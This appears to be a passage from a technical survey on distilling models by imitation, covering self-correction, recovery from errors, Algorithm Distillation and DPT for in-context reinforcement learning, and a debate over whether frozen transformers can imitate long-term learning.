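This result may not apply to a large student that copies a reasoning model's text, because that text contains the teacher's real mistakes, which arise naturally from what came before. Its corrections are also more varied than a fixed announcement. Even the "real" errors in this experiment came from a twin of the student, so the students might do somewhat better or worse on their own errors.

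Whether a model corrects a mistake can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests models on the same errors in their own answers and in someone else's text. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in someone else's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduces this figure by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%. Models therefore seem to have much of the ability but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* also finds that models that saw few corrections in training rarely start correcting themselves, so copying a teacher that often corrects itself may teach a student to start.

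Noticing an error is not always enough to recover from it, though. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four ordinary instruction-tuned models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. Models trained to reason at length seem to recover better. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often reach the right answer after an error is planted in their reasoning.

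Distilled students can also write corrections that are wrong. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model distilled on medical reasoning. Its final answers became more accurate, but its reasoning steps contained more errors, including the steps that revised an earlier claim. Counting corrections in a student's text is therefore a poor way to measure recovery. A better test would compare how often a model repairs its own wrong steps with how often it repairs planted ones, but none of these studies does this for a distilled reasoning model.

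### Learning from what the environment returns

When an agent makes a mistake on a website or in a software tool, the environment often reacts, which gives the agent an advantage over a model solving a maths problem. A student that copies only successes never sees these reactions, as in the earlier flight-booking example.

Zhang and colleagues fill this gap by letting the student try several alternatives to an expert's action in each state the expert visited. The training program carries out these alternatives and records what the environment returns. The student then learns from the results in one of two ways, neither of which uses a reward.

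With implicit world modelling, the student first trains to predict what follows each action, then does ordinary SFT on the expert's actions. With self-reflection, the student compares the results of the different actions and explains why the expert's choice was better. In an online shop, it might write that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit, while the $15 blue one does not. The student then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

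The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are success rates except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
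| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment for all three models tested, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. They used the same number of training updates as imitation but needed extra interaction with the environment. On WebShop, an eighth of the expert demonstrations was enough to beat imitation on the full set.

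A control experiment suggests that the observed results mattered, not just the written explanations. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on its explanations lowered success on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%, and on ALFWorld from 80.5% to 74.2%. After Zhang and colleagues ran identical reinforcement learning on students from each method in three environments, those that had seen the results of other actions still outperformed those that had only imitated.

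These experiments test recovery only indirectly. Each alternative is a single step away from the expert's path, so the student never practises recovering from a long series of mistakes. For world modelling in ALFWorld, the alternatives were random permitted actions rather than the student's own choices. That version still gained 5.4 points over imitation, which suggests that learning how the environment responds is useful even when the student didn't make the mistakes itself.

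### Whose history, and whose next action?

Distilled agents provide a more direct test. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, point out that the history of earlier actions and results in an agent's rollout could come from a different model than the text of the current action. They trained students on all four combinations of student and teacher. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with advice about strategies, tools and common failures added to its prompt. In every case, the student trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

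The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B. ToolQA consists of questions that require tools, and OfficeBench of office tasks.

| History from | Current action from | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
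| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Across three models and four environments, training on student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases, and training on fully student-written rollouts gave the lowest in all 12. Copying the teacher's complete rollouts did nearly as well as the best method, so in this ordinary test, never training on the student's mistakes lowered the success rate only slightly.

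To test recovery, Gao and colleagues had the four Qwen3-14B students continue 100 histories containing errors from each of three environments. The student trained on its own histories with the teacher's actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. The student that had copied complete teacher rollouts was clearly better than the one trained on fully student-written rollouts when starting from scratch, but did only about as well when continuing the histories with errors.

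The training data explain much of this. Between 83% and 85% of the student histories contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with 14–19% of the teacher histories. The teacher could therefore demonstrate many more corrections after a student history, but it needed to write the whole action. When it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80.2% to 56.2% for Qwen3-8B. This resembles the earlier finding that a teacher's advice becomes less useful as the student's partial answer gets longer.

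The best combination, student histories with teacher actions, is close to DAgger. Fully student-written rollouts were still useful in small amounts, especially late in training. The recovery test is limited because its histories came from the model before training, and the errors a trained student still makes may be harder for it to fix.

### Training on recordings of recovery

A student can also learn recovery from fixed recordings that start from failures. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recordings in which an agent working across several computer applications takes over after an error and completes the task. These recordings helped much more than examples of successful work on the same tasks, so the student benefited from seeing recovery and not just from more practice with the applications.

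The ability also transferred to mistakes by other agents. Given three attempts from the earliest takeover point, the student repaired 16.6% of the failures of the agent Kimi-K3, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. For the agent EvoCUA-32B, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%. Most repair attempts still failed, and full recovery remained difficult when the student took over later, after the error had affected more of the work. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) likewise finds that current computer-use agents seldom try to recover on their own and are bad at it when they do.

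A student trained on recordings of failure may learn to make the same mistakes. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, avoids this by leaving failed actions out of the loss while keeping them and the resulting error messages in the student's context. Its students made fewer errors than students trained only on error-free expert recordings. Including the failed actions in the loss reduced the benefit.

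Students trained on corrections sometimes recover in situations that the training did not target. *SteerDistill* (2026) creates training examples by returning an agent to the point just before an error and having a teacher guide it from there. In one test, the distilled student tried to write to a file that did not exist. After the error message, it created the file and tried again. In another, it removed an unsupported part of a messaging command, logged in, and sent the message. These are two selected cases without success rates, so they show only that such recovery is possible.

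### Cars and robots

Self-driving researchers have long added artificial mistakes to recordings of good driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, shifted the recorded car off its path in some examples so that the student could learn to steer back. Some of the altered paths led to collisions or left the road, and extra terms in the loss penalised both.

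Wu and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which Goff and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy only on correct driving. When the policy drove a real car, the car gradually drifted until it straddled the edge of the lane. Goff and colleagues fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the policy to steer back.

Artificial mistakes probably work better in driving than in multiplication because a car half a metre off course looks much the same whether a programmer moved it there or the student steered it there by mistake. The correct response is also easy to calculate. In a written solution, a planted error lacks the reasoning that made the student's own error seem right.

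Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses real mistakes rather than artificial ones to train its robot-control model π*0.6 (2025). Training starts with human demonstrations. The robot then practises on its own, and a person takes over by remote control when it gets into trouble, which produces recordings of recovery from the robot's own mistakes. The company also uses the outcomes of practice to judge which actions brought the robot closer to success. It reports that this training more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. Those figures do not separate the effect of the human corrections from the effect of learning from practice outcomes.

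### Which ingredient did the work?

The cases differ in whether the gain came from examples of recovery, the student's own states, or outcomes.

| Case | Most likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| SCoRe | The student's own attempts together with outcomes |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Examples of recovery, which outcomes then strengthened |
| Li and colleagues | Examples of recovery in a coherent order |
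| Zhang and colleagues | Observed results of actions, without rewards |
| Gao and colleagues | The student's own states with the teacher's corrections |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Examples of recovery |
| *ChauffeurNet* | Artificial examples of recovery and penalties for bad results |
| π*0.6 | All three in combination |

The case for rewards is strongest in SCoRe, where no teacher was available and the model's own corrections were poor. A developer with a capable teacher can have the teacher demonstrate corrections instead. In the agent experiments, this worked well without a reward, as long as the teacher started from the student's mistakes.

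## Can a student learn to experiment by watching experiments?

A student trained to imitate recordings of a teacher learning can then learn new tasks by trial and error, even with its parameters frozen. Imitating an expert that has already finished learning usually doesn't have this effect. Most of the experiments use small artificial worlds, though, and few show whether the student copied the teacher's way of learning or only learned the kinds of answers the teacher found.

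### How a frozen model can learn

Some recordings show how the teacher learned, although critics say that a recording contains only what it had already learned. In the two-door game described earlier, the teacher knows which door pays out more often. Suppose instead that it doesn't, and tries both doors a few times before settling on the one that has paid more. After two losses on the left and two wins on the right, it will probably open the right door, and after the opposite results, the left. A student can predict these choices only by working out from the payouts which door looks better. It can then do the same in a new game of its own, because its own payouts are in its context.

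Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, define an agent's history as all its observations, actions and rewards so far. They call a policy an algorithm if it conditions on a history long enough to cover several attempts at a task. Such a policy's behaviour changes as the history grows, even though its parameters stay fixed.

A student that copies a teacher who doesn't know the hidden fact θ also avoids the false certainty that comes from copying one who does. The uninformed teacher's choices depend only on the history, so $P(a \mid h, \theta) = P(a \mid h)$, and the student has no reason to treat its own choice of door as evidence about θ.

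### Copying an experimenter

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a student can learn to run experiments purely from recordings of experiments. Its simplest world has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The network of influences, their strengths and the amounts of noise change every episode. The student first gets five steps to experiment. In each, it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and observes the others. It then has to make one particular variable as large as possible.

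The expert in the recordings sets each variable once, starting from a random one and continuing in order, and then takes the action that raises the target most. The student learned by behaviour cloning alone. In its training data, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the tests, either D was the best variable to change to raise E, or the best variable affected E through D. The student had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it could not simply apply to D what it had learned about A.

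The student still earned close to the best possible reward. Some simple rules can also do fairly well in this world, such as repeating the experiment that gave the target its highest value or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the target. But the student's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of these rules.

In a further experiment, the student earned much less when it could only watch the variables fluctuate, without setting any of them, so it had been using the results of its experiments. It also did worse when the recordings were less varied. The original training data covered 1,277 different networks of influence. With 428, the student coped less well with the new influence of D on E, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

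The main weakness of this test is that the expert's experiments followed a fixed routine. The student had to interpret the results, but it never had to decide what to try next based on what it had just seen. Lampinen and colleagues made the routine more flexible in a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered and the expert tested only those. The student learned to test the right five, including combinations absent from training. Because it was following a cue, this is better evidence that a student can learn to use experiments than that it can learn to design them.

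### What explanations add

In a more complicated task, the student moves around a room of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. It earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these features, but has to find out which feature determines the reward. For three trials it has a wand that changes one feature of an object. It might turn an object into the only square in the room, then pick it up to see whether it earns a reward. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

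The expert here does respond to results, since it tests colour, shape and texture in that order and stops once it finds the one that matters. Students that copied it could handle new combinations of features and harder arrangements of objects than they had trained on. But they also trained to predict short explanations of each result, such as that shape was the relevant feature. Without these explanations, they learned and generalised much less well.

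Explanations can even supply information that the recorded actions and rewards leave out. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so nothing in the student's experience showed which feature mattered. The students were then tested with objects that were each unique in only one of these features. Students that had predicted explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had predicted explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

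Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, say colour or shape. The model then played a game in which the third feature was relevant. It could solve this game when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably with both.

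The model's performance also depended on how the expert in the examples behaved. In the main test, the expert tried all three features every time, even after finding the right one. When the expert instead stopped after finding the right one, the model did worse, and its performance collapsed if the new feature was texture. Texture came last in the expert's order, so the expert never tested it in these examples. A person who understood the purpose of the experiments would probably have thought of testing texture anyway.

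Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that learn only from recordings, and they cite an earlier study of causal learning in which behaviour cloning did poorly.

### Copying a whole learning process

The experts in these recordings already knew how to experiment. For their method, Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues instead recorded RL algorithms as they learned from scratch.

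1. Run an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many related tasks until it stops improving, and save every observation, action and reward in order.
2. Take stretches of these records that are long enough to cover several episodes.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it in the stretch.
4. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task with an empty context, which fills up with its own actions and rewards.

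The training loss is the SFT loss from the first section, with the history in place of the state. The RL algorithm improves during a recording, so its next action tends to come from a slightly better policy than the earlier actions in the context did. The student has to predict this improvement to predict the next action well.

In the Dark Room task, the student starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a goal square it can't see. It gets a reward only when it is on the goal, which stays in the same place for every episode of the task. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze that the student sees as images. Algorithm Distillation produced students that improved from episode to episode in all three tasks.

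A control called Expert Distillation used the same network, long contexts and loss, but its recordings showed only RL algorithms that had finished learning. These students mostly failed to improve. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its recordings contain no examples of searching. The same problem arises in the earlier corridor task, where a student copies a teacher that already knows which end to walk to.

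This comparison is probably the most informative for ordinary distillation, because the two students differed only in what their recordings showed. A language model that copies polished answers is much like the Expert Distillation student. One that copies long solutions with failed attempts and corrections is learning from something closer to a record of learning, although that record may fit within a single answer.

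Algorithm Distillation needs a long context and many training tasks. In Key-to-Door, students needed two to four episodes in their context to come close to the best possible behaviour. The task has 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. Students trained on 18 or fewer did not improve on new combinations, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and the best students had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

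### Predicting the best action instead

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed what the student predicts. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) also sees a record of earlier interactions with a task, but it is trained to predict the best action for that task, regardless of what the agent in the record did next.

| Method | What the context contains | What the student predicts |
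|---|---|---|
| Expert Distillation | Episodes by a finished expert | The expert's next action |
| Algorithm Distillation | Part of a learning run | The learner's next action |
| DPT | Any interactions with the task, even random ones | The best action for the task |

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a general scheme in which a developer separately chooses the algorithm that produces the history and the expert that supplies the action the model learns to predict. The earlier agent experiments that combined student histories with teacher actions separated the two in a similar way.

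To make one training example for DPT, the developer draws a task τ at random, collects a set D of interactions with it, picks a state s, and looks up the best action for s. The student then learns to predict that action from s and D. In use, D starts empty, and the student repeatedly samples an action and adds the result to D.

None of the training targets is an exploratory action, yet the trained student explores. The reason is that log loss rewards honest probabilities. With enough data, the student's probability for an action a approaches

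$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for task τ. Sampling an action from this mixture amounts to drawing one of the tasks that could have produced D, in proportion to how likely it is, and doing what would be best in that task. This is posterior sampling, the general form of the Thompson sampling that appeared in the two-door game.

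The student therefore keeps trying actions that might still turn out to be the best, and explores less as its uncertainty shrinks.

When a task takes several steps, a student that drew a new task at every step might walk left for one imagined goal and then right for another. For their theorem, Lee and colleagues therefore also show the student its own earlier moves in the episode, and train it to treat them as correct moves for the task. The student then acts as if its first guess were right until the episode ends. The same false certainty trapped the student in the two-door game, but here it is useful because it lasts only one episode, and afterwards the results go into D as ordinary evidence. The experiments used a simpler version that doesn't show the student its earlier moves.

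The theorem also requires that whoever chose the actions in D knew nothing about the task beyond what D shows. If that holds, it doesn't matter which algorithm collected the data, provided the algorithms cover the same possibilities. Records of an informed expert don't meet this requirement.

In tests with five arms, DPT did about as well over 500 pulls as Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms with high average payouts but gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues then used arms whose payouts depended on a few shared features, with context data from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored these features. DPT learned to exploit the features anyway, and nearly matched an algorithm that was given them. The theoretical upper bound on the loss from not always pulling the best arm grows with $d\sqrt{K}$ for DPT and $\sqrt{|A|K}$ for the algorithm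 that collected the data, where d is the number of features, |A| the number of arms and K the number of pulls. With 100 arms and 2 features, DPT's bound is one fifth of the other algorithm's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

DPT also did better than Algorithm Distillation in a 10 × 10 Dark Room, where 80 of the goals appeared in training and the other 20 only in the test. Given records of random wandering that earned 1.1 points on average, DPT earned 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with such records because it predicts a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one. DPT also did better in another comparison, where both methods learned from the same RL runs and DPT took its targets from the trained RL agents instead of from a known solution.

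This makes DPT somewhat less demanding than it seems, but the developer still needs a good solution to every training task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) tries to relax this requirement by giving more weight to recorded actions that worked out better than average. Each action's weight is proportional to $\exp(A(s,a)/\eta)$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage and a smaller η favours good actions more strongly. The student still copies recorded actions, but which ones it copies most depends on their outcomes.

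### The method or the answers?

Most of these results could be explained without assuming that the student has learned how to learn. An RL algorithm that starts from scratch in the Dark Room has to learn how to walk to a goal. The student has already seen many successful walks, so in a new task it only has to find out which square gives the reward and then do what it has seen the teacher do. That alone would make its score rise from episode to episode.

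Some of the evidence for Algorithm Distillation fits either explanation. Laskin and colleagues found that their students needed less experience than the RL algorithms they copied, even when those algorithms did not spread their experience over many parallel copies. That could mean the students learned a faster method, but a student that had learned the possible answers in training would also be faster. The researchers also started some students with episodes from a partly trained agent. The Expert Distillation student stayed at roughly that agent's level. The Algorithm Distillation student improved until it was nearly optimal, but its training data had included nearly optimal play in the same kind of room.

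The new combinations in Key-to-Door are only partly new. The key can be on any of 81 squares, so about 2,000 randomly chosen combinations would include each key position around 25 times. A student could learn to reach each key and each door separately, and then combine the two skills.

The theory behind DPT has a similar limit. Its guarantee for multi-step tasks contains a factor C, the largest ratio between how often a task occurs in use and how often it occurred in training. If a task that occurs in use never occurred in training, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 20 new Dark Room goals, and the student's success on them must come from the way neural networks generalise between similar tasks.

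A slot-machine experiment by Laskin and colleagues is better evidence that a student can copy a method. The good payouts were mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and mostly on even-numbered arms in the test. A student that had copied UCB's learning runs did nearly as well as UCB itself, while one that had copied only expert play did badly. But good even-numbered arms occasionally appeared in training. UCB is also a short formula that needs only the number of pulls and the average payout of each arm, so copying it is much easier than copying an RL algorithm that changes the weights of a neural network.

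A more direct test would be to end the recordings early. Suppose an RL algorithm gradually improves from 0 to 100 points at a game, and the student trains only on the part of each run below 50 points. If the student then scores 80 using strategies that aren't in its training data, it must have learned something about how to improve. If it levels off near 50, it may have learned only the strategies it saw.

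The experiments above can't replace this test, because Laskin and colleagues ran every RL algorithm until it stopped improving, and Lee and colleagues trained their students on the best actions or on the actions of fully trained agents. The Dark Room would also be a poor environment for the test, because there is little left to discover once the student has found the goal.

Success in such a test would be more informative than failure. A student that reaches 50 points has a history unlike any in its training data, and that unfamiliarity might stop it from improving even if it had learned a useful method. It would help to train a second student on the same episodes in shuffled order. If that student did just as well, the order of improvement in the recordings couldn't explain the first student's performance.

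### Making the answers harder to reuse

Another approach is to make the training tasks so varied that memorized answers are of little use. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on recorded RL experience that they scrambled with random projections, turning one task into many. In a balancing task, for example, no particular input is always the angle of the pole, so the student has to infer from experience what its inputs mean and what its actions do.

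Kirsch and colleagues report that their agents then learned in context on quite different control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged cheetah run. This is a much bigger change than moving a goal to another square, so the agents are less likely to have simply reused answers. But it doesn't show whether a student can do better than the best behaviour in its recordings when the task is one it has trained on.

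OmniRL goes further by training on artificial worlds with randomly generated rules and rewards. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), the transformer learns from the histories of several kinds of policy and adapts to a new world using only the information in its context. Because each world has its own random rules, few answers carry over from one to the next, so a student that does well has presumably learned something about how to investigate a world. OmniRL needs a very large amount of training on such worlds, and it works only where states and actions are discrete, as on a board or grid.

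*ICR-RL* uses a general model that predicts numbers from examples in its context. The model was not trained on any RL data, so it is not copying a learner. A hand-written RL procedure supplies the examples and uses the predictions to choose actions. A system can therefore learn from experience while its model's parameters stay frozen, at least when a programmer provides the learning procedure.

### Learning to explore by practising

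A developer can also train a model to explore by rewarding it for its total score over several attempts at the same task. Suppose a familiar method earns 0.5 points per attempt, while an untested method earns 1 point per attempt on 30% of tasks and nothing on the rest. The familiar method is better for a single attempt, because the untested one averages only 0.3 points. Over ten attempts, the familiar method earns 5 points, but trying the untested method once and keeping it only if it works earns an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.15 points. RL therefore favours trying the untested method if it rewards the total over ten attempts, but not if it rewards each attempt separately.

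*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The environment restarts after each episode with the same rules and rewards, and the model keeps the transcripts of all earlier episodes in its context. The measure of success is regret, the total reward the model loses across episodes compared with the best policy. To keep regret low, the model must use its early episodes to do better in later ones.

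For small networks, there are direct comparisons between copying and an older method of this kind, RL².

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Dark Room and Key-to-Door | Algorithm Distillation about equal to RL² |
| Watermaze | Algorithm Distillation within 13% of RL² |
| Slot machines with good payouts moved to other arms | Algorithm Distillation better |
| Dark Room with new goals | DPT better |

Copying does surprisingly well here, given that the RL² networks practised on the tasks themselves. But RL² was at a disadvantage in the Dark Room with new goals, because Lee and colleagues trained it to adapt within four episodes and measured it after those four, while DPT had up to 40. The copying students also relied on a lot of prior RL. Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 complete RL runs for each of their grid tasks and 4,000 for Watermaze. These networks are also tiny compared with language models,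 so the ranking may not hold for those.

However a model acquires this ability, it can use only the experience that fits in its context. Laskin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, because most interesting RL tasks have long episodes and the student needs to see several at once. Language models have much longer contexts than these students, but they still lose what they have learned when the context ends unless something saves it. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, they can often learn a new task well in context, but developers have no universal recipe for carrying that knowledge into later contexts.

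## Can copying a learner reproduce long-term learning?

A student with frozen weights can imitate a short stretch of learning, but probably not learning that takes millions of steps and in which new discoveries keep building on earlier ones. Nobody has proved this limit, and it would apply equally to a frozen model trained by RL. It doesn't apply to a student whose weights keep changing, and some methods use distillation to make those changes.

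The argument for the limit comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera. His examples of real learning are AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. Both acquire new facts and new ways of understanding their subject, and use them to learn more. Byrnes doubts that a longer context or better notes could replace this kind of learning, since no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

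### Watching a network learn Breakout

Suppose a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. It estimates the future score each move will bring, and an update rule keeps adjusting its weights to make the estimates more accurate. A developer trains a transformer on a million steps of this process to predict the network's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play.

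Byrnes accepts that the transformer might play about as well as the network did at the end of the recording. But over the next ten million moves, the real network would keep changing and might discover strategies that appear nowhere in the recording. He predicts that the transformer would not, even if its context could hold all ten million moves.

He contrasts it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that weighs every computer program that could have produced the recording and favours the shorter ones. One of those programs is the deep Q-network together with its update rule, so the ideal predictor would eventually find it and predict how the network keeps improving. A transformer is limited to calculations that fit into a forward pass, a single run through its layers.

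The argument rests on several premises, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal predictor would learn to predict the network's later improvement | Proved, but no real computer can run it |
| A forward pass allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence | Proved |
| A few layers can carry out a few steps of gradient descent | Proved and measured for simple regression |
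| A frozen transformer cannot approximate millions of weight updates | Conjectured |
| Writing out its reasoning does not remove this limit | Conjectured |
| Training would not find a general learning procedure, even if one fitted into the network | Conjectured |
| A language model can use a web of new concepts only once they are in its weights | Conjectured, with anecdotal support |

On whether training could find such a procedure, Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms cover only what can be described in about 100 bits, far less information than a learning algorithm's source code contains.

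### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

For short stretches of learning, there is a precise account of how a frozen network can do it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave small transformers a list of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ that followed an unknown linear rule, and asked for the output for a new input $x_{\text{new}}$. Ordinary gradient descent would start with a rule that always predicts zero. After one step with learning rate η on N examples, its prediction would be

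$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

An attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by the comparison. If the comparison is $x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}$ and the information is $y_i$, the layer computes exactly this sum, so it makes the same prediction as an updated model without changing any weights.

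Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3" and the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. The new input is 4, so the right answer is 12. With η = 0.2, one layer predicts 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. A second layer can take another step and reach 9, and a third can reach 10.5.

A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after rescaling, its weights matched the ones von Oswald and colleagues had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that this is the best solution for one such layer on data of this kind. The network was trained only to predict correctly, not to use gradient descent, so the result counts slightly against the premise that training won't find learning procedures.

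Byrnes himself cites this result to explain how a frozen model can imitate a few weight updates. It supports his view that the amount of learning depends on the number of layers. When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent, because it apparently used its first layer to join them. The evidence covers only small networks and simple problems. The match to gradient descent was worse with the kind of attention that standard transformers use, and von Oswald and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to language models.

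The number of layers is not a strict limit on the number of gradient steps, though. Networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs, which made each step more effective. Linear problems allow much bigger shortcuts. If each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.99, then 1,024 steps multiply it by $0.99^{1024}$, which takes only ten squarings to calculate. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a deep Q-network, whose updates are nonlinear and can each change which games the network plays next.

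### How many steps can a transformer take in sequence?

Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. Layer 7's output at the 12th token can influence layer 8 at the 72nd token, but not layer 4 at that token. A model with 80 layers can therefore do only about 80 layers of work in sequence while it reads, however long the text is. Complexity theorists place a forward pass with limited numerical precision in the class TC⁰, which contains calculations that do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. They generally believe that some ordinary calculations fall outside this class, but they have not proved it.

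Critics of the argument reply that a language model can do more steps in sequence by writing out its work. Each token it writes is fed back in at the bottom layer, so conclusions from the top layers can influence everything that follows. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 800,000 layers of work in sequence. If each of the deep Q-network's million updates takes ten sequential steps, the model would need to write 125,000 tokens to match the total of ten million. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't rule out imitating a long learning process.

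A bigger obstacle is how little information a token can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one holds at most about 17 bits. If the deep Q-network has a million 16-bit weights, writing them all down takes nearly a million tokens, and every update changes them. Imitating the network exactly in text would be too slow to be practical. A rough imitation might need far fewer tokens, for instance if it recorded only the strategies that worked.

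Byrnes grants that a language model could in principle carry out any calculation in writing, because it could follow another program's instructions without understanding them. He doesn't think models could realistically learn this way.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes explains his doubts about written notes with a thought experiment that nobody has carried out. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

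His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means little to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and the model has only one forward pass to interpret it before writing the next token. Writing a note doesn't help, because the model's weights stay the same and it can't interpret the note either. A human student wouldn't understand the sentence at first, but her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks she can read it easily.

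Byrnes's critics answer that the model could write explanations suited to itself, such as describing a matrix as a rule for stretching and rotating arrows. Transformers store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model could use this explanation as a ready-made concept when processing later tokens, much as it uses its weights. RL could train a model to write explanations that it can use, and to try another when one doesn't help. Byrnes replies that good textbooks already contain such explanations, and that no text could teach eigenvectors to this model within a single forward pass.

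The disagreement is about whether a model needs fewer layers to understand its own summary of a concept than to work the concept out from the original text. Suppose the model needs 40 of its 80 layers to work out what a matrix is from the textbook, but only 5 to understand its own summary. It can then use the other 75 on the next concept, summarise that too, and work up through the subject this way. If a summary takes as many layers to understand as the textbook did, writing it frees no layers for the next concept.

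An experiment would need a control. Linear algebra is so widely used that removing everything connected with it would also remove much of physics and statistics, so the model might fail because it was weaker in general. One could train a second copy on the same textbooks and ask both copies the same questions. If only the second copy succeeded, that would support Byrnes. If both failed, the frozen weights would not be the main problem.

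Byrnes also cites experience with existing models. He says they do worst in unusual private codebases with many interdependent parts, and that AI companies would not spend billions of dollars a year on training data if models could pick up new concepts from their context. Both observations fit his view but have other explanations. For example, large codebases are hard to search, and more data would help even a model that learns well in context.

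### Is imitation to blame?

Some critics accept the limit but attribute it to the transformer rather than to imitation. A forward pass has the same number of layers whether its weights come from copying, RL or a programmer who sets them by hand. Byrnes largely agrees, since he also holds that RL cannot teach a frozen model to learn in this sense. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a frozen student trained by RL to learn better during use than a frozen distilled one.

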